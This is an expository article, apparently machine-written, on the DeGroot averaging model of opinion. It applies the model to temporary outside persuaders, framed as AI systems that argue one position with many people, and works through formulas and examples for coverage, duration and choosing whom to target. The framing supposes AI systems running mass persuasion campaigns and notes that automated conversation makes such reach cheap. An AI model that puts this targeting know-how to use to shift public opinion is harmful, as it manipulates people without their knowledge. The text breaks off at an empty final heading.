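# Temporary outside influence in the DeGroot model of opinion, applied to AI persuasion campaigns

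## How opinions spread by averaging

The DeGroot model describes mathematically how opinions change in a group of people who listen to one another. Each person's opinion is a number, and in every round each person replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to. Researchers in several disciplines use the model to work out whether a group will agree, and whose starting opinion will most influence the opinion they agree on.

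Suppose that an AI system holds short conversations with many people over a few weeks, argues for the same position in all of them, and then stops. The people it talked to go on talking to their friends, who talk to theirs, including many who never dealt with the system. The question is how much of the change in opinion remains, and in whom. Modellers have only begun to include such systems. *DeGroot Dynamics on Multiplex Networks with Directed and Acyclic Interlayer Connectivities* (2026), which extends the model to several linked layers of social contact, lists AI agents among the influences that future versions should include. The older theory already covers the period after the system stops, when people talk only among themselves, and the calculation begins there.

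### The averaging rule

Take a group of n people. Person i's opinion after t rounds is p_i(t), a number between 0 and 1, where 0 might stand for complete rejection of some claim and 1 for complete acceptance. Person i puts the weight t_ij on the opinion of person j. Each person's weights sum to 1, and they include t_ii, the weight on the person's own present opinion. A table of these weights, with one row for each listener, is the interaction matrix T. If p(t) is the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds, the whole model fits in one line:

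p(t+1) = T p(t)

A person may give great weight to a colleague who gives them none in return. The weights stay the same from round to round, so each round multiplies the opinions by the same matrix T, and after t rounds they are p(t) = Tᵗ p(0).

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the idea to the social psychologist John French, who in 1956 wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to steer what a group ends up thinking. In French's version, people take the plain average of all the opinions displayed to them, including their own. French stated conditions for unanimity without proving them, and Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. A chapter on the subject appeared in Cartwright's collection *Studies in Social Power* (1959). The statistician Morris DeGroot came to the same procedure in 1974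 while working on how a panel of experts, each with a different probability distribution for the same uncertain outcome, could settle on one. His version allows any set of weights.

### When a group agrees, and on what

Two conditions on T together guarantee consensus, meaning that everyone ends with the same opinion. The network must be strongly connected, so that a path of listening leads from every person to every other, directly or through intermediaries. It must also be aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of all the closed loops of attention have no common divisor greater than 1. This rules out opinions that cycle forever. In the standard example of a periodic network, also used in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010), two people each adopt the other's opinion entirely. If one starts at 0 and the other at 1, they swap opinions every round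 and never agree. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one person gives some weight to their own current opinion, which creates a loop of length 1, as someone would in nearly all real groups.

An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. While people still disagree, at least one person at each end of the range listens to someone whose opinion is closer to the other end. Under the two conditions, this closes the range completely, and everyone's opinions converge.

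The point at which it closes depends on the starting opinions and on T. After t rounds, each person's opinion is a weighted sum of everyone's starting opinions, and the weights are that person's row of Tᵗ. As t grows, the rows become identical. The row they all approach is s = (s_1, …, s_n), and everyone therefore ends at

s·p(0) = s_1 p_1(0) + s_2 p_2(0) + … + s_n p_n(0).

Person i's social influence, s_i, is the share of the final common opinion that comes from person i's starting opinion. The shares sum to 1.

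A short argument, which Golub and Jackson give and which Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, sets out for students, shows how to find s. Start the clock one round late. A group that begins at p(0) and a group that begins at T p(0) are on the same path, one round apart, so they reach the same consensus. This means that s·p(0) = s·(T p(0)) whatever the starting opinions are, and that is possible only if

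sT = s.

For a single person j, the equation is s_j = s_1 t_1j + s_2 t_2j + … + s_n t_nj. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, weighted by how closely each one listens to that person.

The same equation has a consequence on which most of the later calculations rest. Take the average of everyone's current opinion, weighted by social influence, and let one more round of conversation go by:

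s·p(t+1) = s·(T p(t)) = (sT)·p(t) = s·p(t).

While people talk only among themselves, their individual opinions may shift a great deal, but the influence-weighted average of those opinions stays the same. Suppose an outsider shifts person i's opinion by δ and then leaves. The weighted average shifts by s_i δ, where s_i is person i's influence weight, and later conversation within the group doesn't change the average again. The final consensus therefore shifts by exactly s_i δ.

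Golub and Jackson show that when ties are mutual and people divide their attention equally among their contacts, a person's influence s_i is proportional to their number of contacts. In French's three-person chain, where everybody also counts themselves as a contact, the two ends have two contacts each and the middle has three. Proskurnikov and Tempo compute their influences as 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which fits the rule. With unequal weights, the number of contacts no longer reliably predicts influence. In a three-person example from Wolitzky, both of the others listen directly to person 2, while only person 1 listens directly to person 3. Yet persons 2 and 3 have the same influence, 4/11 each, and person 1 has the remaining 3/11. Person 3 keeps three quarters of their own opinion in every round while person 2 keeps only half, which exactly offsets having one fewer listener.

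### Three people in a chain

A small example shows all of this in numbers (own calculation). Three people stand in a chain, and the one in the middle talks to both ends, while the ends do not talk to each other. Everyone puts half their weight on their own opinion and divides the rest among their neighbours:

| | on person 1 | on person 2 | on person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 puts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
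| Person 2 puts | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Person 3 puts | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The influences are s = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which satisfy sT = s. The first column of T gives 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4, the first entry of s, and the other two columns work the same way.

Person 1 starts at 1 and the other two at 0. This could mean that all three rejected a claim, and an outsider has just completely persuaded person 1 and left.

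| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Plain average | Average weighted by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.28125 | 0.25 | 0.21875 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The distance between the highest and lowest opinions halves in every round, and all three people settle at 0.25. Person 1 has lost three quarters of the new conviction, and persons 2 and 3, who never met the outsider, have each gained a quarter. The plain average drops in the first round because the group gives person 1 less than an equal share of its attention (the first column of the weights sums to 3/4). A survey of all three people before and after that round would therefore show the effect partly fading. The weighted average, which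 determines the final opinion, does not change.

If the outsider had convinced person 2 instead, the starting opinions would be (0, 1, 0) and everyone's opinion would be 0.5 after one round, which is twice the effect for the same amount of persuasion.

Social influence determines the group's final opinion, but not how long the group takes to reach it. Suppose all three people keep nine tenths of their present opinion in each round and apply the old weights only to the remaining tenth. Then s and the final value of 0.25 stay the same, but the gap between the highest and lowest opinion shrinks by 5% a round instead of 50% (own calculation). In a slow network, a persuader could leave long before most of the effect reaches the people at the far end.

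### A participant who never gives way

A stubborn agent influences others but never changes its own opinion. In the matrix, it puts the whole weight of 1 on itself. The network is then no longer strongly connected, since nobody's opinion can reach the stubborn agent, but consensus is still possible because strong connection isn't necessary. Proskurnikov and Tempo state that consensus is guaranteed if and only if there is exactly one group whose members all reach one another and listen to nobody outside it, and that group is aperiodic. If there is a single stubborn agent and its opinion reaches everyone, directly or through others, that group is the stubborn agent alone. It then has all the social influence, and everyone ends at its opinion.

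Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that a stubborn agent can bring a whole group to its opinion even if only one ordinary person gives it any weight, provided that the ordinary people form a strongly connected network among themselves. An earlier result had assumed that every ordinary person gives the stubborn agent some weight. Their proof separates the weights that ordinary people put on each other, a matrix Q, from the weights they put on the stubborn agent, a list r. At least one row of Q sums to less than 1, because some of that person's attention goes to the stubborn agent. Over repeated rounds, the influence of the ordinary people's original opinions therefore shrinks to zero, and their opinions approach (I − Q)⁻¹r times the stubborn agent's opinion, where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of (I − Q)⁻¹r is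 1, since every person's weights sum to 1, so everyone ends up with the stubborn agent's opinion. A single listener who gives the stubborn agent a thousandth of their attention leads the group to the same opinion as one who gives it half, only more slowly.

Abrahamsson and colleagues also study a version in which people observe only each other's yes-or-no actions rather than their opinions. Each person chooses "yes" at random, with a probability equal to their current opinion. The ordinary people's opinions still converge in probability to the stubborn agent's opinion.

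Suppose the chain starts again from (1, 0, 0), but person 1 stops listening and stays at 1. After round 1, the other two are at 0.25 and 0, as before. They reach 0.55 and 0.36 by round 4, and 0.96 and 0.95 by round 20, and both eventually converge to 1 (own calculation). When person 1 averaged like everyone else, the group settled at 0.25 from the same starting opinions.

### What the model leaves out

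The model represents each opinion as a number and leaves out the reasons behind it. Two people at 0.5 have the same effect on a friend, even if one has weighed strong evidence on both sides and the other has never thought about the matter. Golub and Jackson point out that the first round of averaging can be perfectly rational if everyone begins with an independent, noisy estimate and weights the others' estimates by their precision. The error begins in round 2, when people hear the same information again by another route and count it as new. Wolitzky treats the model as a rule of thumb, which may still describe real people better than full rationality does, and experimenters have tested it on real groups.

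Opinions also don't fade under this rule. They change only through contact with different opinions, and a person who adopts a new view is not drawn back to the old one. Of the model's omissions, this one matters most for a persuader's lasting effect, because the weighted average stays constant only if opinions don't fade or revert on their own. Friedkin and Johnsen (1997) describe a wider theory in which a group may settle into stable disagreement. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people have an anchor, a standing opinion of their own that pulls them back in each round.

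The weights are fixed as well, so people neither make new friends nor stop listening to old ones. If T changed halfway through, s would change too, and the same push on the same person would have a different effect from then on. Wolitzky mentions a variant in which people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, so the group can split into camps that agree only internally. If a persuader moved someone a long way at once, that person's friends might then stop listening to them. In another variant, most people begin with no opinion and adopt the first one that reaches them. Influence then depends on how many people a person reaches before anyone else does, which may better describe a campaign about something obscure.

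Last, the classical models assume a closed group, which nobody joins or leaves. An AI system that argues with people for a few weeks and then stops is a temporary member. It behaves like a stubborn agent while it is present. After it leaves, the group returns to ordinary averaging, starting from the opinions people hold at that point. *Maximising the Influence of Temporary Participants in Opinion Formation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a variant of the DeGroot model for such temporary persuaders.

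## An influencer who joins for a limited number of rounds

A stubborn agent that stays forever brings everyone to its opinion. Zhuang and colleagues ask what happens if it takes part in only a few rounds. Their example is a company that can afford to broadcast its television commercial only a limited number of times. The company is an outside influencer. It doesn't change its opinion of its own product, and because it isn't a member of the network, nobody hears from it after the last broadcast. The limited period in which it takes part is its window.

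The size of the influencer's effect depends on four factors. Coverage is the set of people who see the commercial. Zhuang and colleagues first measure it by the number of viewers, but later find a better measure. Intensity, λ, is the weight that viewers each give the commercial when they see it. Duration, k, is the number of rounds the influencer takes part in, and timing is the choice of those rounds. Increasing coverage, intensity or duration costs money, but changing the timing does not.

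### The extended matrix

Zhuang and colleagues add one row and one column to the interaction matrix T for the influencer. The larger matrix, A, applies in the rounds when the influencer takes part, and T applies in all the others. In A, each person the influencer contacts gives it weight λ and multiplies all their other weights by 1 − λ, so that the row still sums to 1. Everyone else keeps their old weights and gives the influencer 0. The influencer gives itself weight 1 and everyone else 0.

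Take the chain of three people again, in which person 2 talks to both ends. If an influencer contacts only person 2, with λ = 0.4, the matrix A looks like this (own calculation):

| | on person 1 | on person 2 | on person 3 | on the influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 puts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 puts | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Person 3 puts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The influencer puts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

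In such a round, person 2 averages opinions in the usual way and then moves 40% of the way from that average to the influencer's opinion. Zhuang and colleagues assume the same λ for everyone the influencer contacts, and set the influencer's opinion at 1 and everyone else's starting opinion at 0. The final common opinion then equals I, the influencer's share of it, which is the same kind of quantity as a member's social influence s_i.

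### Following the gap

In the simplest timing, the influencer contacts people, waits while they talk until they agree with one another, and then repeats the process. (If the next contact comes before they agree, the result depends on the whole of T.) When the influencer waits, Theorem 1 of Zhuang and colleagues gives the final opinion exactly. They prove it with matrices, by induction on the number of rounds, but it is quicker to track the gap, which is the remaining distance between people's opinion and the influencer's.

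Suppose that everyone currently agrees on the opinion c, so the gap is g = 1 − c. The influencer contacts some of them. The opinions around each contacted person average c, so that person moves from c to c + λg, while the others stay at c for now. Let S be the sum of the contacted people's social influences s_i. The average of all opinions, weighted by social influence, then rises by Sλg.

The influencer stops, and people talk among themselves. Their conversation leaves the weighted average unchanged, so they all settle at c + Sλg. The gap that remains is

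g − Sλg = (1 − Sλ) g.

Each contact therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − Sλ. The gap was 1 at the start, and after k contacts it is (1 − Sλ)ᵏ. The influencer's share of the final opinion is the rest:

I = 1 − (1 − Sλ)ᵏ.

In the chain, person 2 has half of the social influence. With λ = 0.4, the first contact moves person 2 from 0 to 0.4, and the group settles at 0.2. The second contact moves person 2 from 0.2 to 0.52, which is 40% of the remaining distance to 1, and the group settles at 0.36. The formula also gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the influencer instead contacts person 1, whose social influence is 1/4, the group settles at 0.1 after the first contact and 0.19 after the second (own calculation).

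The derivation also covers cases outside the theorem. If intensity differs from person to person, Sλ becomes the sum of s_i λ_i over the contacted people. If the influencer contacts different people each time, the factors multiply. One contact with person 2 and one with person 1, in either order, leave a gap of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the group ends at 0.28 (own calculation).

### Earlier versions of the problem

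*Space-time budget allocation policy design for viral marketing* (Morărescu, Varma and colleagues, 2020) models a marketer with a fixed opinion who acts in a finite number of campaigns, while consumers influence one another in between. It predates the work of Zhuang and colleagues, who believe that they are the first to study stubborn agents without a permanent presence. Its consumers average continuously instead of in rounds. When the campaigns are far enough apart for people to agree, each campaign multiplies the remaining gap by 1 minus the product of its intensity and the combined influence of the people it reaches. Theorem 1, which came two years later, is based on the same rule.

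In one of their numerical examples, fifteen consumers start with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the marketer wants them at 1. Without advertising, they settle 0.5135 away from the target. One campaign that reaches all fifteen with an intensity of 0.2 reduces the distance to 0.4108, which is 0.8 times as much and matches the formula for S = 1. The consumers had not reached agreement when the campaign began, but this makes no difference when the campaign reaches everybody.

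*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) studies an older, related problem, which it calls the "campaign problem". The persuader also has a fixed number of rounds, but can state a different opinion in each one and aims to have as many people as possible within a target range at the end of the last round, regardless of what they think later. The problem becomes very hard if people ignore opinions too far from their own. With eleven voters and campaigns of seven, eight or nine rounds, Hegselmann and colleagues could show only that the best possible campaign convinces between eight and eleven of them. The short formula for I requires people to give the same weights to the same others however far apart their opinions are.

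### How far opinion moves, and whose

In this model, where opinions don't fade, a temporary influencer has a permanent effect. The formula doesn't include the time since the influencer left. Once people agree, averaging gives each of them the opinion they already hold, so the group stays at 0.36 in every later round.

The influencer also affects people it never contacted. Persons 1 and 3 in the chain end at 0.36, as person 2 does, so no one could tell from a survey taken long afterwards which of the three had met the influencer. *Dynamics-based centrality for general directed networks* (2010) uses this property to measure a person's influence. It sets that person's opinion to 1 and everyone else's to 0, then takes the average response across the network as the measure.

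A lack of connection can protect people from an influencer. If a network consists of separate clusters that don't listen to each other, contacts in one cluster don't change opinions in the others. Morărescu and colleagues also treat such networks, in which each cluster settles on its own opinion. A person nobody listens to has no social influence. If an influencer contacts only that person, nothing changes in the long run, because the person drifts back to the opinion of the people they follow. Theorem 1 excludes both cases by assuming a strongly connected network.

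The influencer's share of the final opinion reduces the members' shares. If the group would have settled at c without the influencer, it settles at (1 − I)c + I after the contacts. Each member's starting opinion therefore counts for (1 − I)s_i instead of s_i. In the chain, two contacts with person 2 reduce the members' influences from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.16, 0.32 and 0.16 (own calculation). The influencer, with 0.36, now has more influence than any member, although it spoke only twice, both times to the same person.

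The longer the influencer stays, the further the whole group moves. As long as Sλ is below 1, each contact closes only part of the gap, so I stays below 1 for any finite k. It approaches 1 only as k grows without limit, as with a stubborn agent who never leaves. The next table shows how the group's opinion rises when the influencer repeatedly contacts person 2 or person 1, with λ = 0.4 each time (own calculation).

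| Contacts so far | Opinion if person 2 is the contact | Added by the latest contact | Opinion if person 1 is the contact | Added by the latest contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.128 | 0.271 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.102 | 0.344 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.027 | 0.651 | 0.039 |

Each further contact adds less because it moves people by a fraction of the remaining distance, which keeps shrinking. λ stays the same throughout, so the decline doesn't come from people tiring of the message. By the tenth contact, contacting person 1 moves the group more than contacting person 2 does, because a group reached through person 1 still has further to go. Bringing the group to 0.9 takes 11 contacts with person 2, or 22 with person 1.

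Morărescu and colleagues interpret the proportional rule to mean that people resist more as their opinions get closer to the advertised one. If each contact instead moved people by a fixed amount, the tenth would move them as far as the first until their opinions reached the end of the scale.

A limited window thus moves the same members of the group, but less far, so an influencer who leaves after one contact has a much smaller effect on them than one who stays for a hundred.

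### Spreading and multiplying

The effect of one contact with the influencer spreads to everyone, but it doesn't multiply the way cases do in an epidemic. When person 2 brings the ends of the chain closer to the influencer, the ends pull person 2 back. *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) describes the weighted average of opinions as a conserved quantity, so conversation redistributes the influencer's effect without adding to it.

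People who measure opinion usually take a plain average, in which everyone counts equally, and this average can change after the influencer has gone. Suppose the influencer contacts m of the n people. Immediately afterwards, the plain average has risen by (m/n)λg. When everyone agrees again, it has risen by Sλg. The ratio of the later rise to the earlier one is

S ÷ (m/n),

which is the average social influence of the contacted people divided by the average social influence in the whole group (own calculation).

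If the contacted people have exactly average influence, the ratio is 1, and conversation spreads the effect from a few people to everyone without changing the total. In the chain, one contact with λ = 0.4 initially raises the plain average by 0.133, whoever the influencer talks to. The increase then grows to 0.2 if the contact was with person 2, who has one and a half times the average influence, and shrinks to 0.1 if it was with person 1. For an influencer who picks people at random, the expected ratio is 1, because the expected influence of a randomly chosen person is 1/n in any network.

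This restriction is useful for estimating a campaign's effect. If the model holds and the contacted people have about average influence, a trial that measures how far their opinions moved already captures the total effect. Adding an allowance for word of mouth would count the same movement twice.

### More people, stronger contacts or more rounds

An influencer with a larger budget could reach more people, make each contact stronger or take part more often. Coverage S and intensity λ appear in the formula only as the product Sλ, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other, as long as neither exceeds 1 (Lemma 1 of Zhuang and colleagues).

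Doubling the duration achieves less than doubling the coverage. With Sλ = 0.1 and k = 2, the influencer removes 0.19 of the gap. Doubling the coverage raises this to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, while doubling the duration raises it to 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 (own calculation). This is because one round with Sλ = 0.2 removes a fifth of the gap, while two rounds with Sλ = 0.1 remove a tenth and then a tenth of what is left, or 0.19 in total. By Lemma 2, multiplying coverage by any whole number r ≥ 2 achieves more than multiplying duration by r. The proof uses only the inequality 1 − rSλ < (1 − Sλ)ʳ.

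Morărescu and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where a marketer has a fixed budget. If the marketer treats all consumers alike, it is best to spend the whole budget in one campaign. If there is a limit on how much a single campaign can affect a person, the marketer should spend up to that limit as early as possible.

Doubling coverage has almost no advantage over doubling duration when Sλ is small. With Sλ = 0.001 and k = 2, doubling coverage gives I = 0.003996 and doubling duration gives 0.003994. With k = 1,000, the results are still close, at 0.8649 and 0.8648 (own calculation). This is because (1 − Sλ)ᵏ is almost equal to e to the power −kSλ when Sλ is small, so I depends almost entirely on the product kSλ. When that product is also small, I is approximately equal to it. A persuader who reaches a small part of a large population and moves each person slightly is in this range,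 so a second round with the same people has almost the same effect as a first round with equally influential new people.

Lemma 2 also compares multiples without accounting for prices. Repeating a commercial may cost much less than finding a second audience of the same size, in which case the extra round is the better purchase even at large doses. An influencer who already reaches everyone cannot buy more coverage.

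Zhuang and colleagues write in their introduction that "the coverage and the duration factor are equally important", which these results contradict. Lemma 1 shows that coverage and intensity are equally important, but Lemma 2 shows that coverage and duration are not. Their conclusion correctly recommends spending on intensity and coverage, so the claim in the introduction is most likely a slip. The claim is still almost true for small doses.

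### Whether the structure of the network matters

Zhuang and colleagues make another claim, with more serious practical consequences. They infer from the formula, whose only variables are k, λ and S, that the network's structure doesn't matter if the influencer waits for consensus. They consider this a great advantage, because a company often doesn't know the structure.

The inference holds only for a given S, and S is a sum of social influences, which depend on the network's structure. Zhuang and colleagues note that the same number of contacted people can have very different combined influence. Comparing the chain with two networks of 100 people, a star and a ring, shows how much this matters. In the star, 99 people talk only to one person at the centre, who weights them equally. In the ring, everyone talks to two neighbours and weights them equally. Everyone gives half their weight to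 their own opinion. The influencer contacts one person twice, with λ = 0.4 (own calculation).

| Network | Person contacted | S | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 3 | the middle | 1/2 | 0.36 |
| Star of 100 | the centre | 1/2 | 0.36 |
| Star of 100 | anyone else | 1/198 | 0.004 |
| Ring of 100 | anyone | 1/100 | 0.008 |

The chain and the star support the claim of irrelevance, since they are very different networks but produce the same 0.36 from the same S. However, a company that knows only that it will reach one person in a hundred could get a result of 0.36, 0.008 or 0.004. In the star, conversation multiplies the initial rise in the plain average by fifty if the person reached is at the centre, and roughly halves it otherwise.

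Large networks show the same dependence. Golub and Jackson show that if ties are mutual and people pay equal attention to all their contacts, even the most influential person's share of influence shrinks towards zero as a society grows, unless one person's links remain a fixed fraction of all links. An influencer who contacts ten people a fixed number of times therefore has a vanishing effect on a growing society without such hubs, but may have a lasting effect on one with them. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, points out that attention from a single highly central person can be enough to make someone central.

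An influencer who does not know the network's structure can contact everybody or choose people at random. Contacting everybody gives S = 1 in any network. Choosing at random gives an expected S equal to the share of the population contacted, but the actual value may be far from that. For example, choosing one person at random from the star gives S = 1/198 with probability 0.99 and S = 1/2 with probability 0.01, which averages 0.01.

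The network's structure also determines how long the influencer must wait between contacts. Morărescu and colleagues calculate a time constant from the network's weights and treat people as practically in agreement once a pause is well above four times this constant. For their network of fifteen consumers, the constant is about 3.28, so the pause must last more than 13 units of time. A window of 60 units would then fit at most five contacts (own calculation). The same window allows fewer contacts in a network where people reach agreement more slowly, so k also depends on the structure.

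All of this assumes that the weights in T stay fixed. *Consensus approximation and impulsive control for a class of uncertain multi-agent dynamics* (Nagy, Busoniu and Morărescu, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a marketer runs one campaign at the start, and afterwards each person's openness to others varies unpredictably between known limits. People still reach consensus, but in general there is no formula for its value, only a lower and an upper bound. The bounds are valid under a technical condition, which held in 96.8% of 10,000 simulated networks when openness depended on people's current opinions.

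The bounds follow from the fact that a person who becomes half as open to others, while everyone else stays the same, doubles their influence relative to everyone else's. Suppose the influencer contacts person 1 in the chain once, with λ = 0.4. With the original weights, the group settles at 0.1. If person 1 then becomes half as open as before, it settles at 0.16. If persons 2 and 3 become half as open instead and person 1 is unchanged, it settles at 0.057 (own calculation). In each case the contact has a permanent effect on all three people, but the size of the effect depends on how they listen to one another after the influencer leaves.

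## Which people to contact

Seeding means choosing which people on a network to contact. This choice can matter more than the number of contacts, as in the star of 100 people. An influencer who can contact m people per round and waits for agreement between rounds does best by contacting the same m people every round, those with the largest social influences s_i.

This follows from the formula for I, as Zhuang and colleagues point out. The influencer's share of the final opinion rises with S, which is the sum of the contacted people's influences. Replacing anyone on the list with a more influential person therefore raises the influencer's share, whoever else is on the list. There is also no reason to vary the list from round to round. Everyone agrees again by the time of the next contact, so the people already contacted are as far from the influencer's opinion as everyone else.

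Johnson, George and D'Souza (2016), in *Strategic Seeding of Rival Opinions*, find the same additive structure in a game where each player plants an opinion in a few people at the start and then leaves the network alone. This structure holds only if people talk until they agree. If the game ends before then, the most influential people may not be the best ones to seed.

### Why permanent seeds are harder to choose

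The problem is very different when the chosen people never give up their new opinion. In the plain DeGroot model, they eventually bring everyone else to that opinion, whoever they are. The choice of whom to contact therefore matters only if something keeps others from fully adopting it, such as stubborn agents on the other side or people's attachment to their initial opinions.

In *Opinion maximization in social networks*, Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas use a model with anchors, where each person's expressed opinion is a weighted average of their own anchor and their neighbours' expressed opinions. A campaign picks m people and holds their expressed opinions at 1 permanently to maximize the sum of everyone's expressed opinions.

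A line of five people illustrates the difference between a temporary influencer and a permanent campaign (own calculation). In the temporary case, each person puts half their weight on their own opinion and splits the rest equally among their neighbours, so their influences, in order along the line, are 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. In the permanent case, every anchor is at 0 and has the same weight as one neighbour.

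| People chosen | S for a temporary influencer | Sum of opinions if the chosen people stay at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 3.67 |
| 1 and 4 | 3/8 | 3.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 3/8 | 3.27 |
| 1 and 5 | 1/4 | 3.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 3.10 |

The temporary influencer gets the same result by contacting persons 2 and 3 as by contacting persons 2 and 4. For the permanent campaign, persons 2 and 3 are the worst pair in the table, worse even than the two people at the ends of the line.

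Gionis and colleagues explain such overlaps with a random walk. The walk starts at some person and at each step either moves to a neighbour or stops at the current person's anchor, with probabilities equal to the weights. It also ends if it reaches a seed. The starting person's opinion is the average of the values at which such walks end. Two neighbouring seeds stop many of the same walks, so each is worth less when the other is present. A permanent seed stops passing on other people's opinions, which changes the network for every other seed. A temporary influencer avoids this problem because the people it contacts go back to ordinary averaging, which leaves the matrix T unchanged.

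Because of these overlaps, ranking people one by one no longer finds the best list. Gionis and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, and a simple case shows the connection (own calculation). Suppose that everyone has d neighbours, all weights are equal and all anchors are at 0. A person outside the list can reach at most d/(d + 1), and only if all d neighbours are on the list. Everyone outside the list can reach that value only if every tie in the network has at least one end on the list. Finding m people who together touch every tie is the vertex cover problem, which is already known to be NP-hard, so a fast way to find the best list would also solve vertex cover quickly.

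Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues (2024) prove in *Targeting Influence in a Harmonic Opinion Model* that even approximating the best result beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard. Their network has no anchors, but committed supporters of other opinions limit how far opinion shifts.

The difficulty of choosing whom to contact also depends on what the campaign changes. Gionis and colleagues show that the choice would be relatively easy if the campaign raised people's anchors instead of their expressed opinions. When ties are equally strong in both directions, the average expressed opinion depends only on the anchors. Raising any one person's anchor by a given amount then has the same effect on the average, so the campaign doesn't need a map of the network.

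### What greedy selection achieves

A common way to avoid this difficulty is greedy selection, which builds the list one person at a time, always adding whoever raises the total most. In the line of five, it picks person 3 first, because the middle is the best single seed, and then one of the ends. The resulting total is 3.27, or 89% of the best possible 3.67 (own calculation).

Greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best total, a result due to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. It holds here because the total is submodular, meaning that adding a person to a list never gains more than adding the same person to a shorter version of that list. Suppose the current list falls short of the best list of m people by some amount. Adding all m of those people would make up at least that shortfall, so at least one of them, added alone, must make up at least 1/m of it. Each greedy step adds the person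 who gains the most, so it leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the shortfall. After m steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the best total, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

Hunter and Zaman (2018) prove in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* that the guarantee also covers a permanent outside influencer who can choose whom to address. In one example, 50 people stand in a line between a stubborn agent at 0 and another at 1. Greedy selection raises the average opinion from 0.5 to 0.988 with nine targets, all close to the stubborn agent at 0, who is the influencer's opponent. The influencer does best by cutting the opponent off from everyone else, and the middle of the line has no special value.

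Hunter and Zaman also tried the method on two networks of Twitter users, one of 104,755 people who discussed Brexit and one of 40,456 who discussed the French Gilets Jaunes protests. Greedy selection from a shortlist raised the average opinion more than choosing people by follower count, posting frequency, or how far each could move the average alone. Hunter and Zaman calculated these gains within the model, and nobody contacted the users. In support of the model, they report a correlation of 0.78 between the opinions it predicts and those they measured from tweets. But people tend to follow accounts they already agree with, which would produce a similar correlation without any persuasion.

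### Large networks

When the outside influence is temporary, contacting a short list of people has little effect on a large population without hubs. If the most influential person has influence s_max, then m people have at most m·s_max between them, and k contacts with each give an I of at most k·m·λ·s_max. In a population of 100 million where nobody has more than 50 times the average influence, ten contacts with each of the 1,000 most influential people move the final opinion by at most 0.0005 if λ = 0.1 (own calculation).

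Golub and Jackson proved that a large society whose members start with independent, noisy estimates will agree on the truth if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks to zero as the society grows. They call such societies wise. In a large wise society, neither one person's error nor one person's conversion has much effect on the consensus.

A wise society has no such protection against broad coverage. Independent errors cancel because they point in different directions, but an influencer pushes everyone the same way. To move the final opinion by 0.01 with one contact each and λ = 0.1, the influencer must reach people whose combined influence is S = 0.1. In the population of 100 million, that means 10 million people of average influence, or 200,000 with 50 times the average (own calculation). The number of people contacted has to grow in proportion to the population. That would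 be very expensive with human canvassers, but a campaign may be able to afford it with automated conversation, which costs little per person.

In other societies, a few people's influence doesn't shrink as the society grows. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, a single leader puts weight 1 − δ on their own opinion and spreads δ over the followers. Each follower puts 1 − ε on the leader and ε on themselves. The leader's influence is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + δ), whatever the number of followers. If each follower puts only 1% of their weight on the leader, and the leader puts 1% on the followers combined, the leader still has half of all the influence (own calculation).

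A person with few followers can also have a lot of influence, so choosing contacts by follower count can miss them. In another example, people stand in a line and put most of their weight on the person before them and a small weight δ on the person after them. Only one other person listens directly to the first in line. But with δ = 0.1, the first person has about 89% of the influence in a long line, so one contact with λ = 0.4 would move everyone by about 0.36 (own calculation).

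Golub and Jackson also prove that a society isn't wise if a small group receives at least some fixed share of everyone's attention, directly or through others. It follows from sT = s that if everyone outside the group gives it at least a share α of their attention, the group's combined influence is at least α/(1 + α), even if its members ignore one another (own calculation). For example, a few commentators who together get 5% of everyone's attention have at least 4.8% of the influence. In a country of 100 million, contacting them has at least as much effect as contacting 4.8 million average people.

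When few people have heard of a topic, a few seeds may also have large influence. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers networks where only some people start with an opinion. Each of those opinions then counts roughly in proportion to the number of ties among the people closest to its source. Networks that are wise in Golub and Jackson's sense may no longer be wise in this case, because the outcome can depend on a handful of sources.

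### How people choose targets

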